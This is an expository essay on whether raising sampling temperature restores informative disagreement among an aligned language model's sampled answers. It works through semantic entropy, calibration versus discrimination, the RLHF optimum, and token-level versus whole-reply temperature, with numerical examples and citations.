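# Whether raising sampling temperature restores informative disagreement in aligned language models

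## Sampling temperature and what makes disagreement informative

Sampling temperature is a number that sets how much chance enters a language model's choice of words. A large language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. If a user asks the same model the same question ten times, the replies may therefore differ in wording or in substance. Differences in substance are useful because they can reveal gaps in the model's knowledge that a user couldn't detect from a single reply. For example, a model that names three different inventors for one device probably hasn't learned who invented it.

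Alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes a model's replies to the same question more alike. This does little harm when the replies are right, but when they are wrong, it removes the disagreement that would have warned of the error. A common remedy is to sample at a higher temperature, or to loosen the rules that screen out unlikely tokens, until the replies differ again. A high enough temperature will make any model's replies differ, in the limit by turning them into strings of random tokens, so renewed disagreement alone is little evidence that the remedy works. It works only if the replies differ more on the questions the model gets wrong and are still worth reading.

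### From scores to probabilities

Write zᵢ for the score of token i (the literature calls it a logit) and T for the temperature. The probability of the token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1, dividing by T leaves the model's scores unchanged. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, A, B and C, with scores 4, 2 and 0.

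| Temperature | A | B | C | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 55 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.7 to 1 |

Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising. A temperature below 1 therefore sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. Near T = 0 the top token takes everything; as T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. The order of the tokens never changes in between, a property that Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, count in temperature's favour. It also sets a limit. Where a wrong token outscores the right one, no temperature will put the right one ahead; heating can only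 make it turn up more often. (One trap for anyone comparing papers: *Control the Temperature* (2025) multiplies the scores by its temperature instead of dividing, so "high" and "low" trade places there.)

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and the many unlikely ones matter more than the three-token example suggests. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". At T = 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, and the six most likely tokens together have 99.9%. At T = 3, "light" falls to 34.4% and the same six tokens fall to about 54%. The other 46% goes to tokens that shared 0.1% at T = 1, and hardly any of them can continue the sentence sensibly.

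### Truncation

Truncation rules cut off that tail before the sampler draws a token. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A looser setting (a larger k, a larger p, or a smaller fraction for min-p) lets more tokens through.

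Samplers commonly apply the temperature before truncating, so raising the temperature can also loosen the truncation, even if the truncation setting stays the same. In the three-token example, a nucleus of 0.9 keeps only A at T = 0.5, but A and B at T = 1. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps one token at T = 0.5, two at T = 1 and all three at T = 2, because a token survives if its score is within T × ln(1/fraction) of the top score. With a fraction of 0.1, this window is 2.3 points wide at T = 1 and 4.6 at T = 2. Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but a higher temperature evens out the odds among them. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes this extreme sensitivity to temperature as a limitation of all three rules.

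Temperature alone therefore does not specify an experiment's sampling distribution, and two experiments at T = 1.5 can sample from very different ones. In the rainbow sentence at T = 3, plain sampling picks "light" about a third of the time, whereas min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes everything except "light" and "sunlight" and brings "light" back up to 80.9%. This difference does not depend on how much answer quality min-p preserves, which is disputed.

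### Base models and aligned models

A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An aligned model has been trained further to follow instructions and satisfy preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of good replies. People then compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce replies with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. The paper also introduces direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same optimum but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

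Preference training changes the spread of answers because its optimum reweights the starting model's replies by their reward. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for a reply y, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained model has π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The weight on a reply grows exponentially with its reward, which shifts probability from badly rated replies to well-rated ones. Some of this narrowing is intended. Rafailov and colleagues give the example that a model should learn that half the population holds a certain misconception, but should not assert it in half of its replies. Other narrowing is less welcome. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters also favour text merely because it is familiar, so the most typical of several equally good replies wins. The amount of narrowing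 varies with the task, the model and the stage of training. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which RLHF narrowed summaries but made no meaningful difference to instruction following, and other work in which some models lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO.

### Measuring disagreement

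Counting distinct strings overstates disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed the measure that most later work builds on. It draws several answers to one question, groups answers that mean the same into semantic clusters, and computes the entropy of the distribution over clusters. Two answers count as meaning the same if a smaller language model judges that each entails the other, given the question. The judge needs the question because "Paris" entails nothing by itself but fully answers a question about the capital of France. Kuhn and colleagues checked the judge against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it right on 92.7% for one dataset and 95.5% for the other. This accuracy is good, but a few comparisons in every hundred still wrongly merge or split answers.

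Their worked example shows how clustering answers by meaning changes the entropy. A model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, so the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33 because two of the strings, with a combined probability of 0.9, now give the same answer.

When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster can stand in for them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call this version discrete semantic entropy, and they found that it performs about as well as the original. With shares q₁, q₂ and so on, the formula is

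H = −Σ q · ln q

If ten answers fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the terms −p ln p are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so H = 0.90. For ten answers, H ranges from 0, when all fall into one cluster, to ln 10, or 2.30, when each has a different meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides H by this maximum so that scores from different sample sizes are comparable, which gives the 6/3/1 split a score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

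If a model gives a rival answer one time in ten, ten samples will miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, in which case the measured entropy will be zero although the true value is 0.33. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that the discrete measure underestimates entropy at the usual sample sizes. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) treat the cluster shares as evidence about an unknown distribution instead of as the distribution itself, and draw more samples on prompts where the estimate is still uncertain. Their estimator detected errors as well as that of Farquhar and colleagues with 59% of the samples.

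If ten draws produce no rival answer, we can look for one by drawing more samples at the same temperature, which gives a better estimate of the model's existing distribution. We can also raise the temperature, but this replaces that distribution with a flatter one, and any entropy we then measure is the entropy of the flatter distribution.

The single-cluster rate is the share of questions on which every sample lands in the same cluster. Semantic entropy is zero on these questions, whether the answer is right or wrong. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 1.0% in one base model to 28.5% in its aligned version.

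### Discrimination and calibration

An uncertainty score can be good in two ways, and results in this field are hard to read without keeping them apart.

Discrimination is the ability of an uncertainty score to rank wrong answers above right ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. If every question has the same uncertainty score, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Liu's AUROC for the single-cluster questions is 0.500 because they all have zero entropy.

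Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence as the share of sampled answers that fall in the largest cluster. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where that share is 70%. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of questions with similar confidence.

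Lamb and colleagues stress that good calibration and a high AUROC can each occur without the other. A model that is right on 70% of questions, and whose largest cluster holds seven out of ten answers on every question, is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the score never varies. A model that is right on half of its questions, and gives ten matching answers out of ten when it is right and nine when it is wrong, has an AUROC of 1. Its calibration is terrible because all the answers with 90% confidence are false.

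Milder versions occur in practice. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, SelfCheckGPT, which scores an answer by its consistency with other samples, had an AUROC of 79.6 out of 100 and a calibration error of 29.3. On the same benchmark, BSDetector had roughly half the calibration error, 15.7, but an AUROC of 45.0, slightly below the 50 expected from random guessing.

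Raising the sampling temperature lowers a model's confidence. Since aligned models tend to be overconfident, this should improve calibration somewhat, almost regardless of its other effects. But calibration can improve without any gain in the ability to identify wrong answers.

### When disagreement carries information

Suppose a model gives ten identical answers to a question it gets right and ten identical answers to a question it gets wrong. The samples alone don't show which answer is wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes the same situation with five answers per question and notes that nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets. Suppose we then draw ten more answers to each question at a higher temperature, and the majority answers stay the same. We can consider two possible outcomes, with each question representing a large group of similar ones.

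| | Majority on the right question | Majority on the wrong question | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before heating | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heating, uneven effect | 9/10 | 5/10 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Heating, even effect | 6/10 | 6/10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Disagreement rises in both outcomes, but only the uneven effect helps a user decide which answers to doubt. It gives the user reason to distrust a 5/10 majority, whereas the even effect produces a 6/10 majority on every question. The even effect still has the lower calibration error, because its 60% confidence is close to the overall accuracy of 50%. An experimenter who tuned the temperature for calibration alone would therefore choose the even effect.

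Disagreement is informative when it is greater on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right, so it can only be judged across a set of questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea in training, rewarding a model so that agreement among its samples becomes evidence of correctness. Disagreement can also be more or less informative. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found a mean of 0.115 on wrong answers and 0.060 on right ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58.

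Raising the temperature can affect two questions unevenly if the leading answer is further ahead on one than on the other. Suppose each answer comes down to a choice between two tokens, and the leading token's score is 8 points ahead on a question the model gets right and 5 points ahead on one it gets wrong. At T = 1, ten draws all agree 99.7% of the time on the first question and 93.5% of the time on the second, so the two will usually look identical. At T = 3, the figures are 51% and 18%, so ten samples are more likely to reveal the difference. If the lead were 8 points on both questions, no temperature would distinguish them. The optimistic case for raising the temperature therefore depends on the leading answer having a smaller lead where an aligned model is wrong than where it is right, even when ten samples at T = 1 don't show it. However, this calculation leaves out the rest of the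 vocabulary, and at T = 3 the rainbow sentence had almost half of its probability in the tail.

Not every error shows up as disagreement between samples. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right variant of a protein in one sample and a neighbouring variant in the next. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently. Disagreement can expose a confabulation, but learned errors are harder to detect this way because the model may give the wrong answer a much higher probability than the alternatives.

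Two further cases complicate the definition. In the first, ten answers are paraphrases of one answer. Disagreement is then large if measured over strings but zero if measured over meanings, and zero is correct because the answers differ only in wording. However, the clustering that groups answers by meaning is imperfect. Farquhar and colleagues report an example in which the question was when a television service launched, and some sampled answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The clustering separated the year from the full date, so the method flagged a correct answer. A higher temperature makes phrasing more varied and odder, which gives the clustering more chances to make this kind of mistake, and the resulting entropy looks just like real disagreement.

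In the second case, the question has many right answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, direct prompting kept returning California and Texas. If a higher temperature adds Ohio and Vermont, semantic entropy rises even though every answer is correct. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* includes a test set of 131 such questions, one of which has 722 acceptable answers. Ten samples that give ten different correct answers have a semantic entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, and so do ten different wrong answers. If a test set mixes these questions with questions that have one right answer, a rise in disagreement may reflect only how open the questions are. More variety on open questions may be welcome for other reasons, but it doesn't indicate error, so results on recovered disagreement are easiest to interpret when every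 question has a single correct answer.

### The argument for raising the temperature

The case for the remedy is seldom written out in full. It needs five premises.

1. Disagreement tracked uncertainty before alignment. Kuhn and colleagues worked with a base model of 30 billion parameters, and on trivia questions it gave an average of 3.89 distinct answers out of ten where it was wrong and 1.89 where it was right, with an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found the base models reliably calibrated at T = 1 when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their explanation is that a model which was 70% confident and 60% right could lower its training loss by shifting some probability elsewhere, and pretraining tends to pick up gains that easy. The calibration did not hold reliably after instruction tuning, nor when base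 models reasoned step by step before answering. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise has base models reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and further training doing the damage. The premise is in good shape, with one complication: Farquhar and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.79 from instruction-tuned and chat models at T = 1, so alignment does not always destroy the signal that heating is supposed to restore.

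2. Alignment only sharpened the distribution, so temperature can undo it. Zhang and colleagues supply the best support. If raters favour typical text, they show, preference training raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1, and a higher temperature is the natural inverse of a power above 1. Their result takes this simple form only among replies of equal true quality. Between a right answer and a wrong one the reward term is still there, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes its effect as an exponential tilt of the base model, which is a different operation from sharpening.

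3. Disagreement does return when the temperature rises. An early form of the thought runs in the opposite direction: *Generating with Confidence* (2023) warns that methods based on sampling cannot be expected to work at very low temperatures, because the answers hardly vary. For the remedy to be practical, the disagreement has to come back in meaning as well as in wording, and at temperatures that people might actually use.

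4. It returns more on wrong answers than on right ones. This is the uneven effect in the thought experiment, and a rise in AUROC is the test for it. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) puts both sides of the matter in one remark: low temperatures understate a model's uncertainty, and high ones add noise that has nothing to do with it. Its own evidence is thin. Across four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, the accuracy gap between reasoning chains that its entropy signal marked as reliable and the rest was 23.1, 16.6, 21.9 and 14.4 percentage points, which hints at a decline without settling anything.

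5. It does so before the answers degrade. There is some room for manoeuvre here, because the answer a user receives need not come from the heated samples. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at T = 1 to measure disagreement and a separate one at T = 0.1 to grade for accuracy. Degraded samples still do damage, though. Ten incoherent replies fall into ten clusters whatever the question, and a measure that is at its maximum everywhere discriminates no better than one that is zero everywhere.

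If base models disagreed mainly where they were wrong, and alignment only sharpened their output distributions, there is reason to expect a higher temperature to restore informative disagreement. The more direct test is a temperature sweep on an aligned model. If disagreement rises faster on wrong answers than on right ones while the text is still coherent, the remedy works, and how the model became narrow hardly matters. If no sweep shows this, the remedy fails even if the sharpening explanation is correct.

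## Whether temperature can reverse what alignment training did

The first two premises are that base models disagreed where they were likely to be wrong, and that alignment training only sharpened the base model's distribution. If both are true, some temperature undoes the training exactly, and a careful enough sweep should find it. If alignment training did something other than sharpening, raising the temperature produces a third distribution instead of restoring the base model's, and nobody can know in advance whether the disagreement in it is informative.

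### Base models before alignment training

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the largest test of the first premise, with more than 650 evaluations of base models and their instruction-tuned ("instruct") versions. They used four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). Each prompt included five examples in the style of answer they wanted, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). They drew 50 replies to each question at T = 1, reduced each to its short answer, and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence.

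The base models were well calibrated on answers of a word or a sentence, and those with under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. Limited evidence from one family of small models suggests that DPO made calibration worse. The base model Mistral-7B and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also gone through DPO was much worse. All three share the same pretraining, so size and pretraining data can't explain the gap.

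Calibration alone doesn't guarantee discrimination, but if a calibrated model's confidence varies from question to question, its disagreement must carry some information. Suppose such a model is 90% confident on half the questions and 50% confident on the other half. It answers 70% of the questions correctly, five out of six of its errors are in the less confident half, and its AUROC is 0.74.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation, that pretraining picks up easy gains, on a proof that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of a certain kind would lower its test loss, which is the loss that pretraining minimises, measured on the test questions. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply that expresses the model's most common answer to a question by the same factor, which depends on the model's confidence in that answer. For a model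 that is 70% confident but only 60% right, the best factor is 0.64. After renormalising, confidence falls to 60%, and the part of the loss that depends on the choice of answer falls from 0.696 to 0.673.

They prove that equivalence in full. The rest is a conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker statements. They conjecture that pretraining finds such gains when they are easy to learn, which is the case when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing its first token. Because a model writes one token at a time, it can make "Paris" less likely only if it already encodes which first tokens lead to that answer. To test the conjecture, they trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models to immediately output the distribution of the model's final answers to GSM8K questions. The more closely the add-on's output matched the actual distribution, the better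 calibrated the model tended to be.

Chain-of-thought breaks this condition. On a hard maths problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. Base models that reasoned first were poorly calibrated on both maths datasets because they were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, yet it appeared in only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. Instruct models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Because a higher temperature generally lowers confidence, it would worsen the instruct models' calibration on GSM8K and improve it on OpenMathInstruct-2. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so the favourable results for base models apply to only some uses of the assistants built from them.

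Preference training does not push a model towards calibration the way pretraining does. On a set of questions where one answer is right 60% of the time and its rival 40%, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the probability. If the reward is one point for a right answer, expected reward is highest when the model always gives the more likely answer. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages this. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so the theory gives no reason to expect much harm from it, which is consistent with the Mistral comparison.

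In an earlier paper, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead found that instruction tuning harmed the calibration of the base model LLaMA-7B, that synthetic instruction data made this worse, and that RLHF left calibration roughly unchanged. They measured confidence in single tokens: the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name, or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Nakkiran and colleagues measured it over the meanings of whole answers, so both results can be right. The disagreement still matters for the second premise, because the mathematical argument for sharpening concerns preference training. Supervised fine-tuning fits the model to new examples, and there is no general reason for that to be equivalent to raising the old probabilities to a power.

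The first premise also fails where users would most want it to hold. The theory assumes that the test questions resemble the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to break down on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. If a base model was already confident in a misconception, even perfectly undoing the alignment training would restore that confidence.

Overall, the premise is well supported for short, direct answers to ordinary questions.

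### One temperature for a whole model

Much of the second premise's plausibility comes from one short experiment. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mostly studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters, but they also briefly tested models trained with RLHF. These models looked very poorly calibrated. Dividing their scores by 2.5 largely fixed this, and the same divisor worked on three different evaluations.

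The repetition is striking because one temperature should correct every task if RLHF sharpened the model's probabilities by one fixed power, but not if it distorted each task differently. Kadavath and colleagues also point to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. However, they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

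The experiment also tested something narrower than disagreement among sampled answers. The model saw a question with lettered options, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each letter. They did not sample free text or group answers by meaning. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model the options because otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of a single answer. The format therefore removes the paraphrases that semantic entropy is designed to handle.

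Tests with one-token answers make temperature look more effective than it is in general, because flattening the distribution over tokens is then the same as flattening the distribution over answers. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) regard token temperature as an effective correction for the next token of a multiple-choice answer, but say that it rapidly degrades longer text.

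Better calibration on lettered options also doesn't imply better discrimination. With two options, a model's confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. Dividing every gap by 2.5 leaves the questions in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stays the same however much calibration improves. With more options the order can change a little, but not necessarily in a useful direction. Raising the temperature may still help someone who can't read the probabilities and has to draw ten samples, as in the earlier example of leads of 8 and 5 points, by revealing a difference that was already in the scores.

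### What preference training does to the probabilities

Whether a single temperature can work in general depends on what preference training does to a model's probabilities. Training with a penalty for drift maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model, r(y) the reward for a reply y, and β the strength of the penalty. The expectation is an average over replies drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same replies, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. Now define

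π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. This is the reweighting formula that Rafailov and colleagues use, and it shows what a temperature would have to undo. Raising the temperature over whole replies gives

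π*(y)^(1/T) ∝ π₀(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y)/(βT))

The temperature weakens the reward, as intended, but it flattens the starting model by the same power. For the result to equal π₀, the two effects must cancel for every reply, which requires

r(y) = β(T − 1) · ln π₀(y) + constant

Raising the sampling temperature can reverse alignment training only if the reward increases linearly with the log probability that the starting model gave the reply. In that case, training just sharpens the starting model's distribution.

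Zhang and colleagues give a reason why part of the reward might behave like this. They model it as the true quality of the reply, plus α times ln π₀(y), plus noise, with α measuring how much raters favour typical text. The optimum is then

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among replies of equal true quality, the second factor is constant, so their relative probabilities differ from the starting model's only by the power γ. Setting the temperature to T = γ would restore the starting model's proportions among those replies. Jokes about coffee may come close to this condition, since many are about equally good.

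To check whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two replies in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another. These figures are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply, so the estimates don't convert directly into a temperature. If they did, a β of 0.1 would require a temperature of about 7. Slocum and colleagues report that text sampled token by token often becomes unintelligible at temperatures just above 1.

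The quality term matters for factual questions because right and wrong answers are not equally good. At T = γ, the formula leaves the starting model multiplied by exp(r_true(y)/(α + β)), and the effect of this factor depends on the raters. If they can't tell which answer is right, their ratings favour neither, and the sharpening account holds. If they can tell, training has moved probability towards the right answer, and few people would want that reversed. If they reliably prefer a wrong answer, raising the temperature weakens that preference but doesn't remove it. The same training run can contain all of these cases, and the same sampling temperature applies to each.

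To see how much this loses, consider a numerical example with two questions, X and Y, each with two possible answers. The starting model gives the two answers to X roughly equal probability and gives one answer to Y a fairly high probability. The reward favours the leading answer strongly on X and mildly on Y.

| Share of the leading answer | Starting model | Odds multiplied by | Aligned model, T = 1 | Aligned model, T = 4 |
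|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question X | 50% | 55 | 98% | 73% |
| Question Y | 95% | 2.7 | 98% | 73% |

Before alignment, the model was undecided on question X and gave one answer to question Y a probability of 95%. The aligned model gives identical probabilities on both questions, and they stay identical at any temperature. A temperature of 1.33 restores the original probabilities on Y, but restoring those on X would take an infinite temperature. No procedure that uses only the aligned model's answer probabilities could reveal that the model was once undecided on X.

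Slocum and colleagues show that the reward can easily outweigh the starting model's probabilities. If a share p of raters prefers the first of two replies, training multiplies the starting model's odds in favour of that reply by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer the first reply, β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both replies equal probability, training raises the first reply's probability to 99.9999%.

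A temperature of 10 over whole replies would turn this back into 80%, but that would mostly recover the raters' disagreement about the replies rather than the starting model's uncertainty. Suppose the starting model had given the favoured reply only 10%. Training would still make that reply almost certain, and raising the temperature to 10 would bring it down to 76%, which is close to the raters' 80% and far from the model's original 10%. The recovered disagreement is therefore informative only if raters divide on the questions that the model gets wrong.

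Temperature also can't restore replies to which a very lopsided starting model gives zero probability. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that these replies keep zero probability after training, however much raters like them, even if another measure from the same family (the f-divergences) replaces the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Changing the temperature raises each probability to a power and rescales the results, so a reply with zero probability still has zero probability afterward.

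*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) revisits the result that, for a single choice among options, the heated distribution is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence of all distributions with the same entropy. Here the original is the aligned model's distribution, so raising the temperature adds the required spread and otherwise changes that distribution as little as possible. This uses no information about the base model, so it isn't "undoing alignment".

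The formula describes the optimum, but real training stops short of it and uses an imperfect reward model, so an aligned model could be closer to a sharpened base model than the formula suggests, or further away. There is some evidence that it's close, at least for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised a base model's probabilities for whole replies to a power above 1 and sampled from the result, without any training. This nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and could do better on the programming test HumanEval.

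Unlike power sampling, however, reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the samples. If the training only raised the model's probabilities to a power, both methods should have narrowed the samples to a similar degree, unless the training corresponded to a much higher power than the one Karan and Du used. Sharpening may explain much of the gain in accuracy without fully explaining the lost disagreement.

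### Whole replies and single tokens

The calculations so far have raised the temperature over whole replies. Ordinary samplers raise it one token at a time, because renormalising over whole replies would require summing the probabilities of every possible reply, each raised to a power, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. The two methods are identical for a single-letter answer but generally differ for anything longer. The difference is large enough that raising the temperature token by token would not reverse alignment training even if the training had only sharpened the distribution over replies.

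Suppose a base model gives answer A with probability 0.4, always in the same words, and answer B with probability 0.6, split equally among six phrasings with probability 0.1 each. The first token determines whether the answer is A or B, and later tokens determine the phrasing. Suppose alignment training then squares the probability of every complete reply and renormalises. A has 0.4² = 0.16 and B has 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so their shares become 0.73 and 0.27. The majority answer changes from B to A because squaring shrinks each of B's small probabilities by a larger factor than A's single large one.

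Taking the square root undoes squaring and corresponds to T = 2. Applied to the first token, it changes the probabilities from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.62 and 0.38.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| After squaring whole replies | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Then T = 2, token by token | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Then T = 2, over whole replies | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

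Token-by-token heating has restored nearly all the entropy lost in alignment training. But A is still more likely than B, and no temperature will restore B's lead, because temperature preserves the order of the first tokens' probabilities. B only approaches a tie as T grows without limit. If B is the right answer, a user who samples the heated model will see about as much disagreement as the base model would have shown, but most of the sampled answers will be wrong.

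The error grows with the number of ways to phrase an answer. If B had 1,000 equally likely phrasings instead of six, squaring would leave A with 99.8%, and T = 2 would lower that only to 95%, compared with 40% in the base model. A paragraph-long explanation can be phrased in vastly more ways than a one-word answer.

Karan and Du prove the general point for low temperatures, where they say people commonly assume that lowering token temperature is the same as sharpening the distribution over whole replies. Sharpening whole replies weights a candidate token by raising the probability of each possible completion to a power and then adding the results, which favours tokens with a few very likely continuations. Token temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power, which favours tokens with many unlikely continuations. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning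 with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) show that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for replies of two tokens.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the exact correction. Each candidate token's probability, once raised to a power, must be multiplied by a factor. That factor is the sum of the probabilities of all the token's possible continuations, each raised to the same power. They state the result for sharpening, but the algebra also holds for flattening. In the example with T = 2, the factor is 1 for A, which has one continuation, and 6 × √(1/6), or 2.45, for B. The square root of B's probability is 0.52, and multiplying it by 2.45 gives 1.28, against 0.85 for A. Renormalising gives the correct probabilities, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for A.

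The factor also shows when token temperature is good enough. At the last token nothing follows, so every factor is 1 and the two methods agree. If the six phrasings of B had each begun with a different token that determined the rest of the wording, T = 2 on the first token would have restored 0.40 and 0.60 exactly. The error comes from variety in wording after the answer has been chosen, as in a reply that opens with the answer and then explains it.

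Applying the correction takes a lot of computation because the sampler must look ahead from every candidate token. Ji and colleagues estimate that Karan and Du's method takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on MATH500, and their own faster method still samples continuations for several candidates at each step. Both groups built their methods to sharpen base models. Using them to flatten an aligned model could favor incoherent tokens, because with a power below 1 the correction factor is larger for tokens that leave many continuations open, as incoherent tokens may.

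Applying temperature to each token can even change the ranking of complete replies. Suppose the first token of a reply has two options, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The first option leaves no further choice, so that reply has probability 0.40. The second option leads to another choice between two tokens, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the likelier of its two replies has probability 0.42. At T = 2, that reply drops to 0.33, while the first rises to 0.45. Slocum and colleagues count this as a defect, because applying temperature to whole replies would always keep the best-rated ones most likely.

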